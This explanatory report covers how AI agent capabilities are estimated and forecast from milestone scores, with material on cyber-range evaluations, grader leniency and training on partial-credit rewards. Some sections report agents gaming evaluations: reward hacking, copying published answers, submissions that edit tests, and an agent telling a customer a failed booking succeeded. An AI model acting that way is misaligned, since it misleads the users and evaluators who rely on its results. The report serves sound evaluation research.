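Under the strict rule, the estimates were good. Only the first task's success rate fell outside the 97.5% interval, and that rate rests on a single successful run. When only the final answer counted, the estimate was too low for all ten tasks, and for seven of them the observed success rate was above the interval. Chance could explain the small misses on two of the seven, the marathon and Collatz tasks, but other misses were large. For example, agents got the freon answer right in 91% of runs, but the estimate was 56%.

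This happens because agents can finish a task without following the milestones. In the freon task, 33 of the 91 successful runs gave the right final answer after a missing, wrong or out-of-order milestone submission. The method estimates only how often runs like the other 58 occur. Some of the 33 may have done the intermediate work correctly but reported it badly, but users who want the right answer would count them all as successes. Because the method leaves out every alternative route, this error always makes the estimate too low. That is dangerous when researchers are testing whether an agent can do something harmful.

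Højmark and colleagues chose highly sequential tasks, which should favour the method. They expect larger errors on tasks such as debugging a large program, where the agent can fix the faults in any order. More recent evidence supports the concern about alternative routes. In *Imaging-101* (2026), agents write software that reconstructs scientific images from raw measurements. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on three of the 22 tasks where both its plan and its component functions were wrong, and on one of the six where only the plan was wrong. The published rates imply 17 successes in total, only five of them on tasks where both the plan and the functions were right, so a method that required both would have missed the other 12.

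The ten-task comparison provides little evidence about the rare successes for which Phuong and colleagues designed the method, because nine of the tasks had final-answer success rates of 25% or more. It also dates from 2024 and used models that are now far behind the best. Later research has mostly examined the method's assumptions one at a time. A stronger agent may know more ways of finishing a task, which would make the underestimate worse, but it may also follow a prescribed sequence more reliably.

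### Rare-event sampling

Engineers have long faced the same problem with accidents too rare to appear in a reasonable number of simulations. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) explains one of their solutions, subset simulation, which replaces the rare event with a series of more common events, each a subset of the one before. To estimate how often a power grid becomes unstable, for example, an engineer simulates many random conditions and measures how close each comes to instability. The engineer sets a threshold that the closest 10% cross, generates new conditions beyond it, and repeats these steps until the threshold reaches instability. If this takes three rounds, the estimated probability is 10% × 10% × 10%, or 0.1%. *Efficient Sampling and Sensitivity Analysis of Rare Transient Instability Events* (2025) recommends at least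 1,000 samples per round, far more runs than researchers usually do with agents on long tasks.

Subset simulation can't miss a route to the rare event, because any condition that makes the grid unstable has also crossed every earlier threshold. Milestones don't have this property, since an agent can finish without passing the third one. Researchers might avoid part of the problem by starting new runs from the moment an agent has reached any three of the ten milestones, instead of after the third one. Every run that ends with all ten has passed that point, whatever order it followed. Researchers would need to check milestones throughout the run and count a correct final answer as reaching all ten, so that a run that skips milestones still counts as a success.

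*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) applies subset simulation to single responses from language models. It estimates how often random prompts cause a model to write at extreme length or repeat itself. Each threshold is a level of severity, measured for example by the number of tokens in the response, and the method generates new prompts similar to those whose responses crossed it. It produced estimates for twelve models with as few as 200 evaluations. The estimates depend on how the researchers generate the prompts, so they are useful for comparing models but don't show how often ordinary users would see the behaviour.

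Researchers using importance sampling instead sample from an altered process that makes the rare event common, then multiply each result by its probability under the original process divided by its probability under the altered one. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues used this method in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) to estimate how often a small model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. To generate samples, they cut an existing story at some point, had the model write a new ending, and accepted or rejected the result according to how far it moved towards the rare behaviour. They describe the study of rare events in language models as "still in its infancy", and their example is far simpler than an agent working for hours with real software.

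A second method from Phuong and colleagues shows why the weights are essential. When an agent can't pass a milestone, an expert looks through several possible next actions, ranked by the probability the model assigns them, and picks the first that would make progress. If the expert picks the i-th action, the method multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)). This factor is a half even when the model's top choice is right. Højmark and colleagues found that the resulting estimates had little relation to actual success rates. On the repeated doubling task, which the agent completed in 96% of runs, the estimate was 0.4%. Eight successive halvings give about the same figure, so the estimate was low because the task was long, even though the agent found every step easy.

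### When the agent fails from every starting point

The milestone method gives an estimate of zero if the agent fails every run at even one milestone. Researchers can still calculate an upper bound, which can be very low. In one of Phuong and colleagues' tests, two early Gemini models failed all ten of their unaided runs at each of four milestones. According to *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026), the reported upper bound on the chance of completing the whole task was below 1 in 2,700, at a 97.5% level. Forty failed runs of the full task would give an upper bound of about 9% at the same level.

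The lower figure comes from a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every pass rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely at each milestone, independently of the others. Given ten failures at each milestone, the product of the four pass rates has a 97.5% probability of falling below this figure. The figure therefore depends on the assumptions that justify multiplying the pass rates. Suppose an agent picks the right approach in 10% of sessions and always finishes when it does, so its success rate is 10%. If researchers test four milestones in fresh sessions from prepared files, the agent has to pick the right approach again each time. It passes each milestone 10% of the time, and the product is 0.01%, a thousandth of the true rate. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use a similar two-milestone example to show that limits on average pass rates are not enough. Continuing from the agent's own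 transcripts would avoid much of this error, since they record the approach that worked. But an agent that fails every run at the first milestone has no such transcripts.

A limit on one run also doesn't show how likely the agent is to succeed if it keeps trying. Using the same forty failures, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many attempts an agent can make before its chance of completing the task could exceed 1%, counting each try at a milestone as one attempt. The answer is at least 169 if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but 10 if it keeps the milestones it has already passed. Many real agents are closer to the second case because their files remain after a failed attempt.

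## Does rising partial progress predict full success?

The evidence from successive models is mixed on whether rising milestone completion leads to full success, and it gives little indication of when an agent will first finish. If each new model reaches more milestones, arithmetic supports expecting a later one to finish, as long as no single milestone is much harder than the rest.

### How steady gains can look like a jump

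Suppose a developer releases six models, each better than the last, and tests each on a task with 32 ordered milestones. Each model has a constant conditional pass rate, as in the ordered model described earlier.

| Conditional pass rate | Average milestones reached | Success rate | Chance of any success in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 0.08% | 0.8% |
| 85% | 5.6 | 0.6% | 5% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3.4% | 29% |
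| 95% | 15.3 | 19% | 88% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% | over 99% |
| 99% | 27.2 | 72% | over 99% |

With ten runs per model, the first three models would probably record no successes, and the fourth would record about two. Someone who looked only at success would see no progress for three releases and then a sudden improvement. The average number of milestones more than doubles over those three releases, so someone who tracked it would have some warning.

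Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made a similar argument about language models' answers to single questions in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Other researchers had reported "emergent" abilities, which seemed to be absent in small models and to appear abruptly in larger ones. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps came from the scoring. A sum counts as correct only if every digit is right, so a model that gets steadily better at single digits scores close to zero on long sums until it gets nearly every digit right. When they gave credit for partly correct answers, the improvement looked gradual. Larger test sets also showed that the small models' accuracy was very low but not zero.

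Jason Wei, lead author of the 2022 paper that popularised the term "emergent abilities", replied that people who ask for a sum want the exact answer, so a jump in exact answers matters even if another score rises smoothly. Du, Zeng and colleagues challenged the argument more directly in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They found that on some tasks, even with smoother scoring, models did no better than guessing until their average error in predicting text fell below a threshold.

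The 2023 argument is also limited for forecasting because Schaeffer and colleagues started from abilities that had already appeared and looked for a score that rose smoothly beforehand. A forecaster has to choose the score in advance and know how high it must go before success appears.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks that an agent has to attack without human help. One range, "The Last Ones", divides an attack on a company network into a sequence of 32 steps, ending with control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it.

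Two models tested by April 2026 seem to fit the pattern in the table. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and finished none of its ten runs. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 runs.

In the ordered model, an average of 16 steps corresponds to a success rate of about 22%, and an average of 22 steps to about 46%. Both figures are higher than the observed rates, but ten runs are too few to rule them out. An agent that finishes 22% of its runs has a 9% chance of failing ten in a row, and one that finishes 46% has a 25% chance of finishing three or fewer. Someone who knew only that Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps could therefore reasonably have forecast that a somewhat better model would sometimes finish.

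However, most of the rise from an average of 16 steps to 22 came from the successful runs, so it was not itself an early warning of full success. Mythos Preview's three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps. Its other seven runs averaged about 18 steps, only two more than Opus 4.6. Leaving out Mythos Preview's best runs understates its progress a little, but the comparison shows that agents can start completing the task without the typical failed run getting much further.

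By May, AISI had tested a later version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that this version finished 6 of 10 runs, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. The difference may be partly luck, because two equally good agents would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time.

Progress on the early steps was a poor guide to progress on the later ones for at least one model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) compared closed models with ones that anyone can download. GLM-5.2, the strongest downloadable model it tested, reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model and kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11, but then stalled and got about as far overall as the older Opus 4.5. It also matched Opus 4.6 at all four difficulty levels on separate tests of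 individual skills. A forecast based on the first 11 steps or the skill tests would have been too high. AISI points out that step counts alone can't show whether a stalled model lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

### When one obstacle decides the result

A single hard milestone can keep the success rate at zero even if an agent learns to reach all the others. Suppose the last of ten ordered milestones is beyond every current model. As models improve on the first nine, the milestone rate can climb from 30% to 90% while the success rate stays at zero. If a later model then passes the tenth milestone in 30% of its runs, the success rate jumps from zero to 30%, but the milestone rate only moves from 90% to 93%. The earlier rise in the milestone rate would have wrongly suggested that success was getting closer, and it would not have helped predict when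 a model would pass the tenth milestone.

The obstacle may also have little to do with what the test is meant to measure. AISI designed its second range, "Cooling Tower", around operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Mythos Preview could not complete it in April, but the model got stuck in sections that involved ordinary IT, and the operational technology part was largely untested. AISI therefore warned that the failure did not necessarily show weakness in operational technology. In May, AISI reported that the newer checkpoint had completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts. Anyone who took the April failure as evidence that the model lacked operational technology skills would probably have expected success to take longer.

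The success rate changed even more abruptly on "Zero Energy", a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the counts as 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the observed success rate rose from zero to 100% between models released about four months apart.

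AISI had not expected this, even though it had followed agents step by step on earlier ranges. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." His surprise is a reason for caution about forecasts in this field, but it isn't a clean test of whether milestones predict full success, because Zero Energy was new and no earlier model had a record of partial progress on it. A set-up error also gave the agents more access at the start than AISI intended, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Thesis9 adds that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts, in which case the jump would partly reflect the limits of the test.

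Forecasts can be wrong even when they draw on many tasks. AISI also estimates how long a cybersecurity task can be, in human working time, before leading models' success rate falls below 80%. In February 2026, it estimated that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any one model moved the estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, but the next two leading models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded the trend. AISI says its fitted curve is not a prediction, and the curve is based on success rates, not milestones. The episode is still a reason not to treat a close fit to past models as evidence about the next one.

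### Successive models on the same tasks

Li and colleagues' command-line benchmark allows a rough check of whether partial credit predicts later success, because it includes older and newer models from the same families. The table compares the credit earned by three older models with the number of tasks their successors passed at the 0.95 threshold.

| Older model | Average credit | Tasks passed (of 46) | Newer model | Tasks passed (of 46) |
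|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 0.10 | 0 | Grok 4.5 | 13 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.25 | 0 | Kimi K2.7 Code | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.27 | 1 | GPT-5.5 | 7 |

Grok 4.20 earned the least partial credit of any model in the study. Its successor, Grok 4.5, earned the most and was the most successful of the newer models. A low milestone rate is therefore a poor reason to expect slow progress. Three pairs of models are too few to show that partial credit is useless for forecasting, particularly as developers may change far more between some releases than others.

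The next step in the GPT series, from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, is a weak example of the opposite problem, in which credit rises but completion doesn't. Li and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol earned more credit, but both models passed seven tasks. The increase was small and each model had only one run per task, so the comparison could easily have missed a real improvement in completion.

### Are near misses an early signal?

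Li and colleagues believe that near misses (scores from 0.75 up to 0.95) will often show gains in ability before pass rates do. This is a conjecture, because they ran only one round of tests and did not track near misses over time.

It is plausible that a modest improvement could turn many near misses into passes. Of the 782 runs, 68 scored between 0.85 and 0.95, and 50 passed. If a modest improvement carried all 68 over the threshold, the number of passes would more than double. The Kimi models also fit the conjecture, since Kimi K2.6 had five near misses and no passes, and Kimi K2.7 Code passed three tasks.

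A stricter check would be to see whether those three passes came on tasks that Kimi K2.6 had nearly completed. Even if they did, those tasks might just be easier, and a better model would probably pass easier tasks first anyway. Near misses would be a useful signal only if they predicted success better than a task's general difficulty does, measured, for instance, by other models' scores on it.

The last few points of credit may also be hard to get. In *SWE-Residual*, agents that failed on nearly finished work had usually left the same tests failing. Seven models narrowly failed the same legal task in Li and colleagues' benchmark, which looks more like one shared obstacle than seven separate signs that success is near.

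The best score on the older tasks also barely rose in the second version of the benchmark. It would probably have risen more if near misses usually turned into passes within a generation or so. However, corrections to the tasks may have hidden a larger gain, and weaker models could have caught up without raising the best score.

### Forecasting the rest of a run

Forecasts of partial progress can be very accurate over a few hours. ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) gave five models 134 tasks in areas such as software engineering, scientific research and mathematical proof. The models worked on each task for 12 hours, three times over, and a hidden grader scored their work at regular intervals. Averaged over all the tasks, each model's best score so far closely followed a curve called a log-sigmoid:

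P(t) = P_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

P(t) is the average best score after t hours, P_max is the level the curve approaches, t_mid is the time the model takes to reach half that level, and β controls how steeply the score rises. If P_max is 60 points, t_mid is 2 hours and β is 1, the average score is 30 after 2 hours, 45 after 6 hours and 51 after 12. It reaches 90% of P_max after 18 hours but 99% only after 198.

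ByteDance Seed explains the S-shaped curve by treating a task as a network of parts, in which completing one part makes others easier to complete. In the simplest case, each completed part makes the others easier in proportion to its share of the score. The rate of progress, measured against the logarithm of time, is then proportional to x(1 − x), where x is the share already completed. Progress is slow at first because few completed parts are making the others easier, and it slows again near the end because few parts remain.

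The researchers tested the log-sigmoid curve as a forecast by fitting it to only the first 6.5 hours and comparing it with the remaining 5.5. The typical error was less than one point on a 100-point scale for all five models. The test was fairly easy, because a best-so-far score can't fall and averaging over 134 tasks removes most of the irregularities. Three other S-shaped curves fitted the full runs almost as well, with typical errors of about 0.40 points compared with 0.39 for the log-sigmoid. The data support a smooth curve that gradually levels off, but give little reason to prefer the log-sigmoid in particular.

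Individual tasks were much less predictable. Some had long plateaus followed by sudden breakthroughs, and on others the agent's work got worse for a time. An average can rise smoothly without smooth progress on any task. If a hundred tasks each jump from no progress to completion at a different time, their average will rise gradually, even though the earlier results on any one task wouldn't have predicted its jump.

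The curve does not predict task completion either. ByteDance Seed chose tasks on which no current agent could reach the highest possible score, so P_max is the average score a model approaches, not the share of tasks it will finish. An average of 60 could mean 60 points on every task, or full marks on 60% of them and nothing on the rest. *EdgeBench* also reports that the speed at which agents improve during a run has doubled roughly every three months across models released since September 2025. A forecaster could extend that trend to estimate when a future model will reach a given average score within 12 hours, but not when any model will first complete a particular task.

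### What a proper test would need

A proper test would follow successive models on the same tasks, with the same milestones, scoring rule, and limits on time and tokens. On The Last Ones, models kept completing more steps as they used more tokens, and AISI expects that to continue beyond its limit of 100 million. AISI ran two of the oldest models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, only up to 10 million tokens. Comparing their final step counts with those of newer models would mix the effect of better models with that of a larger token budget.

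Researchers would also have to record their forecasts before any model succeeds. If they only look back from successes, they will nearly always find earlier partial progress, because an agent that completes 32 ordered steps must first be able to complete 16. They will also miss the equally important tasks on which models made good progress for several generations and then stayed stuck.

Each forecast should be a probability for a specific event, such as a company's next model finishing a given task at least once in 20 runs. Researchers could then calculate a Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy:

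Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

N is the number of forecasts, fᵢ is the forecast probability for event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always gives 50% scores 0.25. Even if milestone completion had risen before every success, it would add nothing unless forecasts that used it beat forecasts based on simpler information, such as models' results on shorter tasks.

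Such a test would need many runs of each of many tasks, since one range gives only a few related outcomes. Ten failed runs don't show that a model can't complete a task, so a newer model's apparent breakthrough may be something its predecessor could already do occasionally. With 100 runs per model, researchers could forecast the success rate instead of the date of the first success, which depends partly on luck.

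AISI's newer ranges could provide some of the data. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reports similar results for the two models on three new ranges, and neither completed AISI's hardest range. If AISI published how many steps each model completed on that range, along with a dated forecast of when a downloadable model will first complete it, later tests could show whether the step counts had improved the forecast.

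## How can an agent earn milestone credit without the ability being tested?

A milestone rate is useful for ranking or forecasting only if agents reach the milestones by using the ability under test. But an agent can also earn credit for easy opening steps, for conditions that were already met when it started, or for wrong work that a check or judge accepts. Designers can find many of these faults before release by scoring work whose quality they already know, such as a correct solution, an untouched project or a deliberate cheat.

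### Easy milestones

Suppose a task has ten equally weighted milestones. Six are easy, such as opening a file or finding a web page, and four are hard. An agent that always reaches the easy ones and never a hard one scores 60%. An agent that also reaches one hard milestone in every run scores 70%. On the hard milestones alone, they score 0% and 25%. The overall rates differ by only ten points, and the 60% makes an agent with none of the required ability look fairly capable.

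Hacking challenges often begin with easy milestones. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) divided ten challenges into milestones taken from published solutions, ranging from identifying a service on the target machine to gaining full control of it. The best of ten models reached 35% of the milestones on average, but in pilot tests no agent gained full control in any challenge. Many agents scanned the target and found useful files, then failed at later stages that needed a longer plan or an unusual method. The agents made most of their progress in the first 20 of up to 60 steps.

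Early milestones measure some relevant skill, since an attacker has to find a service before exploiting it. Publishing the pass rate for each milestone would let readers see where an agent's credit came from. Designers could also run a weak model first and treat the milestones it reaches as the easy ones, which is safer than relying on their own sense of what is easy. If the weak model reaches six of ten milestones, a stronger model's 60% completion rate is little evidence of the ability being tested.

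### Credit for doing nothing

Some scoring rules give credit to an agent that does no work. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found this in τ-bench-Airline, a test of customer service agents. Some of its requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent should refuse them. An agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. The empty responses left the bookings unchanged, which is the correct outcome for an impossible request, so the agent passed without showing that it understood the ticket rules.

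Those figures are success rates, but milestone rates can have the same fault, because many tasks include conditions that already hold at the start. A programming task may require that existing functions still work, and an office task may require that other customers' records stay the same. If three of ten milestones are of this kind, an agent that does nothing scores 30%.

Researchers can measure the problem with a trivial baseline, an agent that does nothing useful. If the baseline scores b and the real agent scores M, then

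corrected rate = (M − b) / (1 − b)

If conditions that are already met at the start account for 30% of the credit, an agent that scores 52% has earned about 31% of the credit that required work. This correction assumes that the agent left those conditions intact. If it broke some of them, it reached more of the other milestones than the corrected rate suggests.

A cleaner approach is to design the scoring so that idle agents earn nothing. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) does this for 100 programming tasks. Its software builds a task only if the reference solution scores 1 and both the untouched repository and a change that only adds a comment score 0. Every criterion must also fail individually on the two idle submissions, so no criterion can give credit for something that was already true. If a task needs a condition such as leaving the repository's own tests alone,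 the designers can make it a gate, which the agent must pass but which earns no credit.

Baselines that follow simple strategies are worth running alongside an idle agent. An idle agent wouldn't reveal the six easy milestones in the earlier example, because opening a file takes an action. In one film-editing task from *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (Zhao, Cao and Hu, 2026), an agent chooses shots for a trailer and earns credit for how well its choice overlaps with the real trailer. Choosing nothing scores zero, but choosing every available shot scores an average of 0.478 out of 1. An untrained model's score of 0.657 looks less impressive compared with 0.478 than with zero.

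### Shortcuts

A check may test only part of what the user asked for. *OSWORLD 2.0* gives the example of a task to find the shortest walking route. If the grading program checks only that the route passes through the right places, a driving route can earn credit. To find such loopholes, the benchmark's designers reviewed tasks by hand, had coding agents write tests that tried to exploit the scoring, and inspected what agents did in trial runs. They also looked for ways to earn credit by altering files, browser storage or project data instead of doing the work.

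Li and colleagues put most of their benchmark's credit on hidden tests, which can catch a program tailored to the visible examples by using inputs with renamed fields, missing values, added noise or rotated images. But hiding a test doesn't correct a bad criterion. A hidden test that checks only the places on a route would still accept the driving route.

An agent can also pass a separate check for each part of a program when the parts don't work together. *SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents' scores on visible tests with their scores on hidden tests that combine several features. The gap between the two scores was larger for larger programs. Agents could write components that worked separately without designing them to work together. *SpecBench* calls this gap "reward hacking", meaning that the agent satisfies the scoring without achieving its purpose, but an honest agent that is bad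 at integration would produce the same gap. In either case, passing many separate checks is weak evidence that the whole program works, particularly on the large tasks for which researchers most often use milestones.

An agent can also earn credit by copying a publicly available answer. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that required an efficient sorting network, a fixed sequence of comparisons that puts a list in order. The task mentioned that the best known solution was public. The agent submitted the published design and received full credit, and the record of its run contained no independent search. The agent may not have broken any rules, but its score is not evidence that it can discover such a design.

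They measure the effect of a shortcut as

G = score with the shortcut − score without it

on the same task. In the paired comparisons they could make, G ranged from 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. A comparison of this kind requires a case where a shortcut affected the score, so the range doesn't describe how inflated a typical benchmark score is. Their wider audit covered 2,385 runs from 15 benchmarks and used a language model to identify shortcuts, with further checks against the run records. In one of the benchmarks, Frontier Science, it found evidence of shortcuts in 67.0% of runs.

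Designers can also check a grader by writing submissions that cheat. Vrdoljak and colleagues did this for 30 of their tasks, with submissions that edit the tests, recognise the specific inputs used in grading, or switch off the feature under test. The grader must fail all of them. This protects only against cheats the designers thought of, so it is still worth reading the highest-scoring runs after release.

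### Lenient judges

A language model that judges whether an agent reached a milestone may rely on the agent's own account of its work. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens for whole tasks. The judge read the record of each run, including the agent's messages and tool results. It didn't see the benchmark's verdict, which for τ-bench comes from comparing the final database with the correct one. A false pass is a failed run that the judge calls a success.

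The paper tests three sets of instructions for the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The first is a general rubric written by hand, and the second adds four labelled examples to it. The third comes from the paper's own method, RubricForge, in which a language model repeatedly revises the rubric after seeing runs that the judge got wrong.

| Instructions for the judge | False passes among 52 failed runs | Successes recognised out of 10 |
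|---|---|---|
| General rubric | 9 (17%) | 2 |
| General rubric with four examples | 17 (33%) | 3 |
| RubricForge rubric | 6 (12%) | 2 |

In one false pass under the general rubric, the agent told the customer that the booking was successful, although the booking system had returned an error because the payment didn't add up. Quinn and colleagues say that RubricForge over-credits "roughly half as often" as the general rubric, but a drop from nine false passes to six is a reduction of a third, and a difference of three runs is weak evidence. On WebShop, a simulated shopping benchmark, the two rubrics did almost equally badly, passing 23 and 22 of 47 failed runs.

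The false-pass rate also makes these judges look more reliable than they are. It is the share of failed runs that the judge passed, and it looks modest mainly because the judge seldom passed anything. With the general rubric, the judge passed 11 of the τ-bench runs, and nine of those had failed. With the RubricForge rubric, it passed eight, and six of those had failed. A larger, newer model would probably do better, but researchers need to measure both kinds of error before they can know how far to trust a judge's passes.

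Judge errors of this kind raise the scores of weak agents most. If the judge credits a share f of the missed milestones and rejects a share g of the reached ones, then

reported rate = M × (1 − g) + (1 − M) × f

Suppose f is 17%, as for the general rubric, and g is zero. An agent that reached 20% of the milestones then has a reported rate of 34%, and one that reached 80% has a reported rate of 83%, so the gap between them shrinks from 60 points to about 50. Researchers who have measured f and g on a sample of human-checked milestones can use the formula to estimate M, provided the judge's error rates are similar for each agent.

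A judge can also make mistakes because it works from a poor summary. Al-Kaswan and colleagues had one model summarise each long run and another judge the milestones from the summary. They measured agreement with human labels using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Kappa ranged from −0.33 to 0.72 across twelve pairings of models. All four pairings in which Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries scored worse than chance, although the same model reached 0.71 when judging another model's summaries. The best pairing came close to the human raters, whose agreement with each other averaged 0.78.

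### Letting the judge abstain

A record of a run may not contain enough information to decide whether the agent reached a milestone. Qin, Yin and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories*, therefore let their judge answer yes, no or "abstain" for each item on a checklist. It may count displayed file contents and tool outputs as evidence, but not the agent's own claims. The score is

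score = yes / (yes + no)

so the items on which the judge abstains affect neither the top nor the bottom of the fraction. If a ten-item checklist gets five yeses, two noes and three abstentions, the score is 71%. Counting the abstentions as failures would give 50%.

Qin and colleagues tested whether the judge was using the evidence by replacing the decisive fact in a record with a plausible but wrong one. After 218 such replacements, 73.5% of the yes answers became no and 4.6% became abstentions. The judge usually responded to the changed evidence, but it still gave credit in about 22% of cases despite the wrong fact. In a much smaller check, four runs in which the agent did no substantive work all scored zero.

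When the judge can abstain, an agent whose record contains little evidence may get a high score based on a few visible items, so Qin and colleagues also report coverage, the share of items the judge could decide. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, the judge abstained on 42.1% of items, and 58 of 74 pairs of one successful and one failed run got tied scores. People who rated runs on other tasks from the records alone also had trouble telling successful runs from failed ones. They gave successful runs an average progress rating of 8.86 out of 10 and failed runs 7.88.

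### One fatal error among many correct items

An agent can get a high average score despite an error that makes the whole result unacceptable. If it satisfies 24 of 25 items in a payment task but sends the money to the wrong supplier, it scores 96%. This error lowers the score even less if the designer adds more items.

Qin and colleagues report a second measure, "Perfect", beside the checklist score. It is 1 if the judge answers no to none of the items and 0 if it answers no to any of them. Three invented runs on a ten-item checklist show why readers need coverage as well:

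| Judge's answers | Checklist score | Perfect | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 yes | 100% | 1 | 100% |
| 9 yes, 1 no | 90% | 0 | 100% |
| 6 yes, 4 abstain | 100% | 1 | 60% |

The Perfect metric separates the run with a violation from the flawless one, even though their checklist scores are close. But it also counts the run with four undecided items as flawless, and any of those items could hide a serious error.

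A run can score Perfect and still fail if the checklist or the record misses the reason for the failure. In one spreadsheet task, the record supported all nine items, but the saved file failed the benchmark's own tests. Perfect agreed with the official result in 66.4% of 4,455 runs. It also treats trivial and fatal errors alike, since a misplaced heading and a payment to the wrong supplier both reduce it to zero. To separate such errors, someone has to decide in advance which items are essential. Vrdoljak and colleagues ask the engineer who writes each task to do this, and they cap the score, for example at 0.60, when a run fails an essential item.

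### Valid work that earns too little

Stricter checks meant to prevent undeserved credit may also reject correct but unusual solutions. This is especially likely when the milestones come from one published solution. Al-Kaswan and colleagues warn that such a solution may leave out intermediate steps or describe only one of several workable routes, although they found no alternative routes in the runs they checked by hand.

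If an agent completes a ten-milestone task by a route that skips five of the milestones, its milestone rate for that run is 50%, even though the user has everything they asked for. When success requires only the correct final result, a run that succeeds without full milestone credit means that either the milestone list is too narrow or the final check is too lenient. Researchers can find such runs automatically and read them.

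Tests written for one solution often have this fault. Vrdoljak and colleagues describe an OpenAI audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, which grades solutions with tests written for the original repair. The audit found serious faults in the tests or problem statements of 59.4% of the problems. Audits of such benchmarks have found both tests that reject valid alternatives and tests that accept incomplete work, so the net effect could raise or lower an agent's score.

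Designers can test for undeserved failures in much the same way as for undeserved credit. For 35 tasks, *ExpertCrowd-SWE* adds an alternative valid solution that the grader must accept. *OSWORLD 2.0* looked for correct work that lost credit over harmless formatting differences. It loosened the check where the acceptable outcomes could be listed, and otherwise made the instructions more specific or removed the task.

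### Training agents on milestone rewards

An agent can also learn during training to collect intermediate credit. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned high rewards on the tasks it attempted. Developers often add rewards for partial progress, because a model that almost never finishes a task would learn very little if only finishing were rewarded.

Using the plain milestone rate as a training reward can favour the wrong strategy. An agent that always reaches seven of ten milestones but never finishes scores 70%, while one that finishes half of its runs and reaches no milestones in the rest scores 50%. Training on that rate would therefore favour the agent that never finishes.

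Zhao and colleagues observed something similar when they trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to edit film trailers. One version received a reward only for the quality of the finished edit. Two others also received a reward for each turn, based on how a language model judged the action. The weight on this extra reward stayed fixed for one and fell to zero partway through training for the other.

| Training reward | Average score | Runs cut off by a limit | Tool calls per run |
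|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 0.284 | 1.5% | 61 |
| Finished edit only | 0.413 | 0.3% | 52 |
| Finished edit and each turn, fixed weight | 0.334 | 44.1% | 166 |
| Finished edit and each turn, weight reduced to zero | 0.447 | 6.2% | 100 |

With the fixed weight, the reward for individual turns kept rising late in training while the reward for finished edits fell. The model went on inspecting the film and often ran out of time or other resources before submitting anything. The reward for individual turns was still useful early on, since the version that received it only at the start did best overall. Even the fixed weight helped on the longest type of task, raising the score from 0.201 to 0.239.

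These results apply only partly to milestones. The judge rewarded good individual actions, and a model can take an unlimited number of those, whereas a task has a fixed number of milestones. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRCA*, address the problem of repeated payment directly. Part of their reward pays only when an action meets a condition for the first time:

reward for step t = Φₜ − Φₜ₋₁

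Φₜ is the weighted total of conditions met at any point up to step t. Over a whole run, these rewards add up to the final value of Φ, so the agent gains nothing by meeting the same condition again. Zhang and colleagues combine this with another reward that the agent can earn repeatedly, so their full method reduces the incentive to repeat conditions but doesn't remove it. They report that it outperformed the training methods they compared it with on shopping and search tasks.

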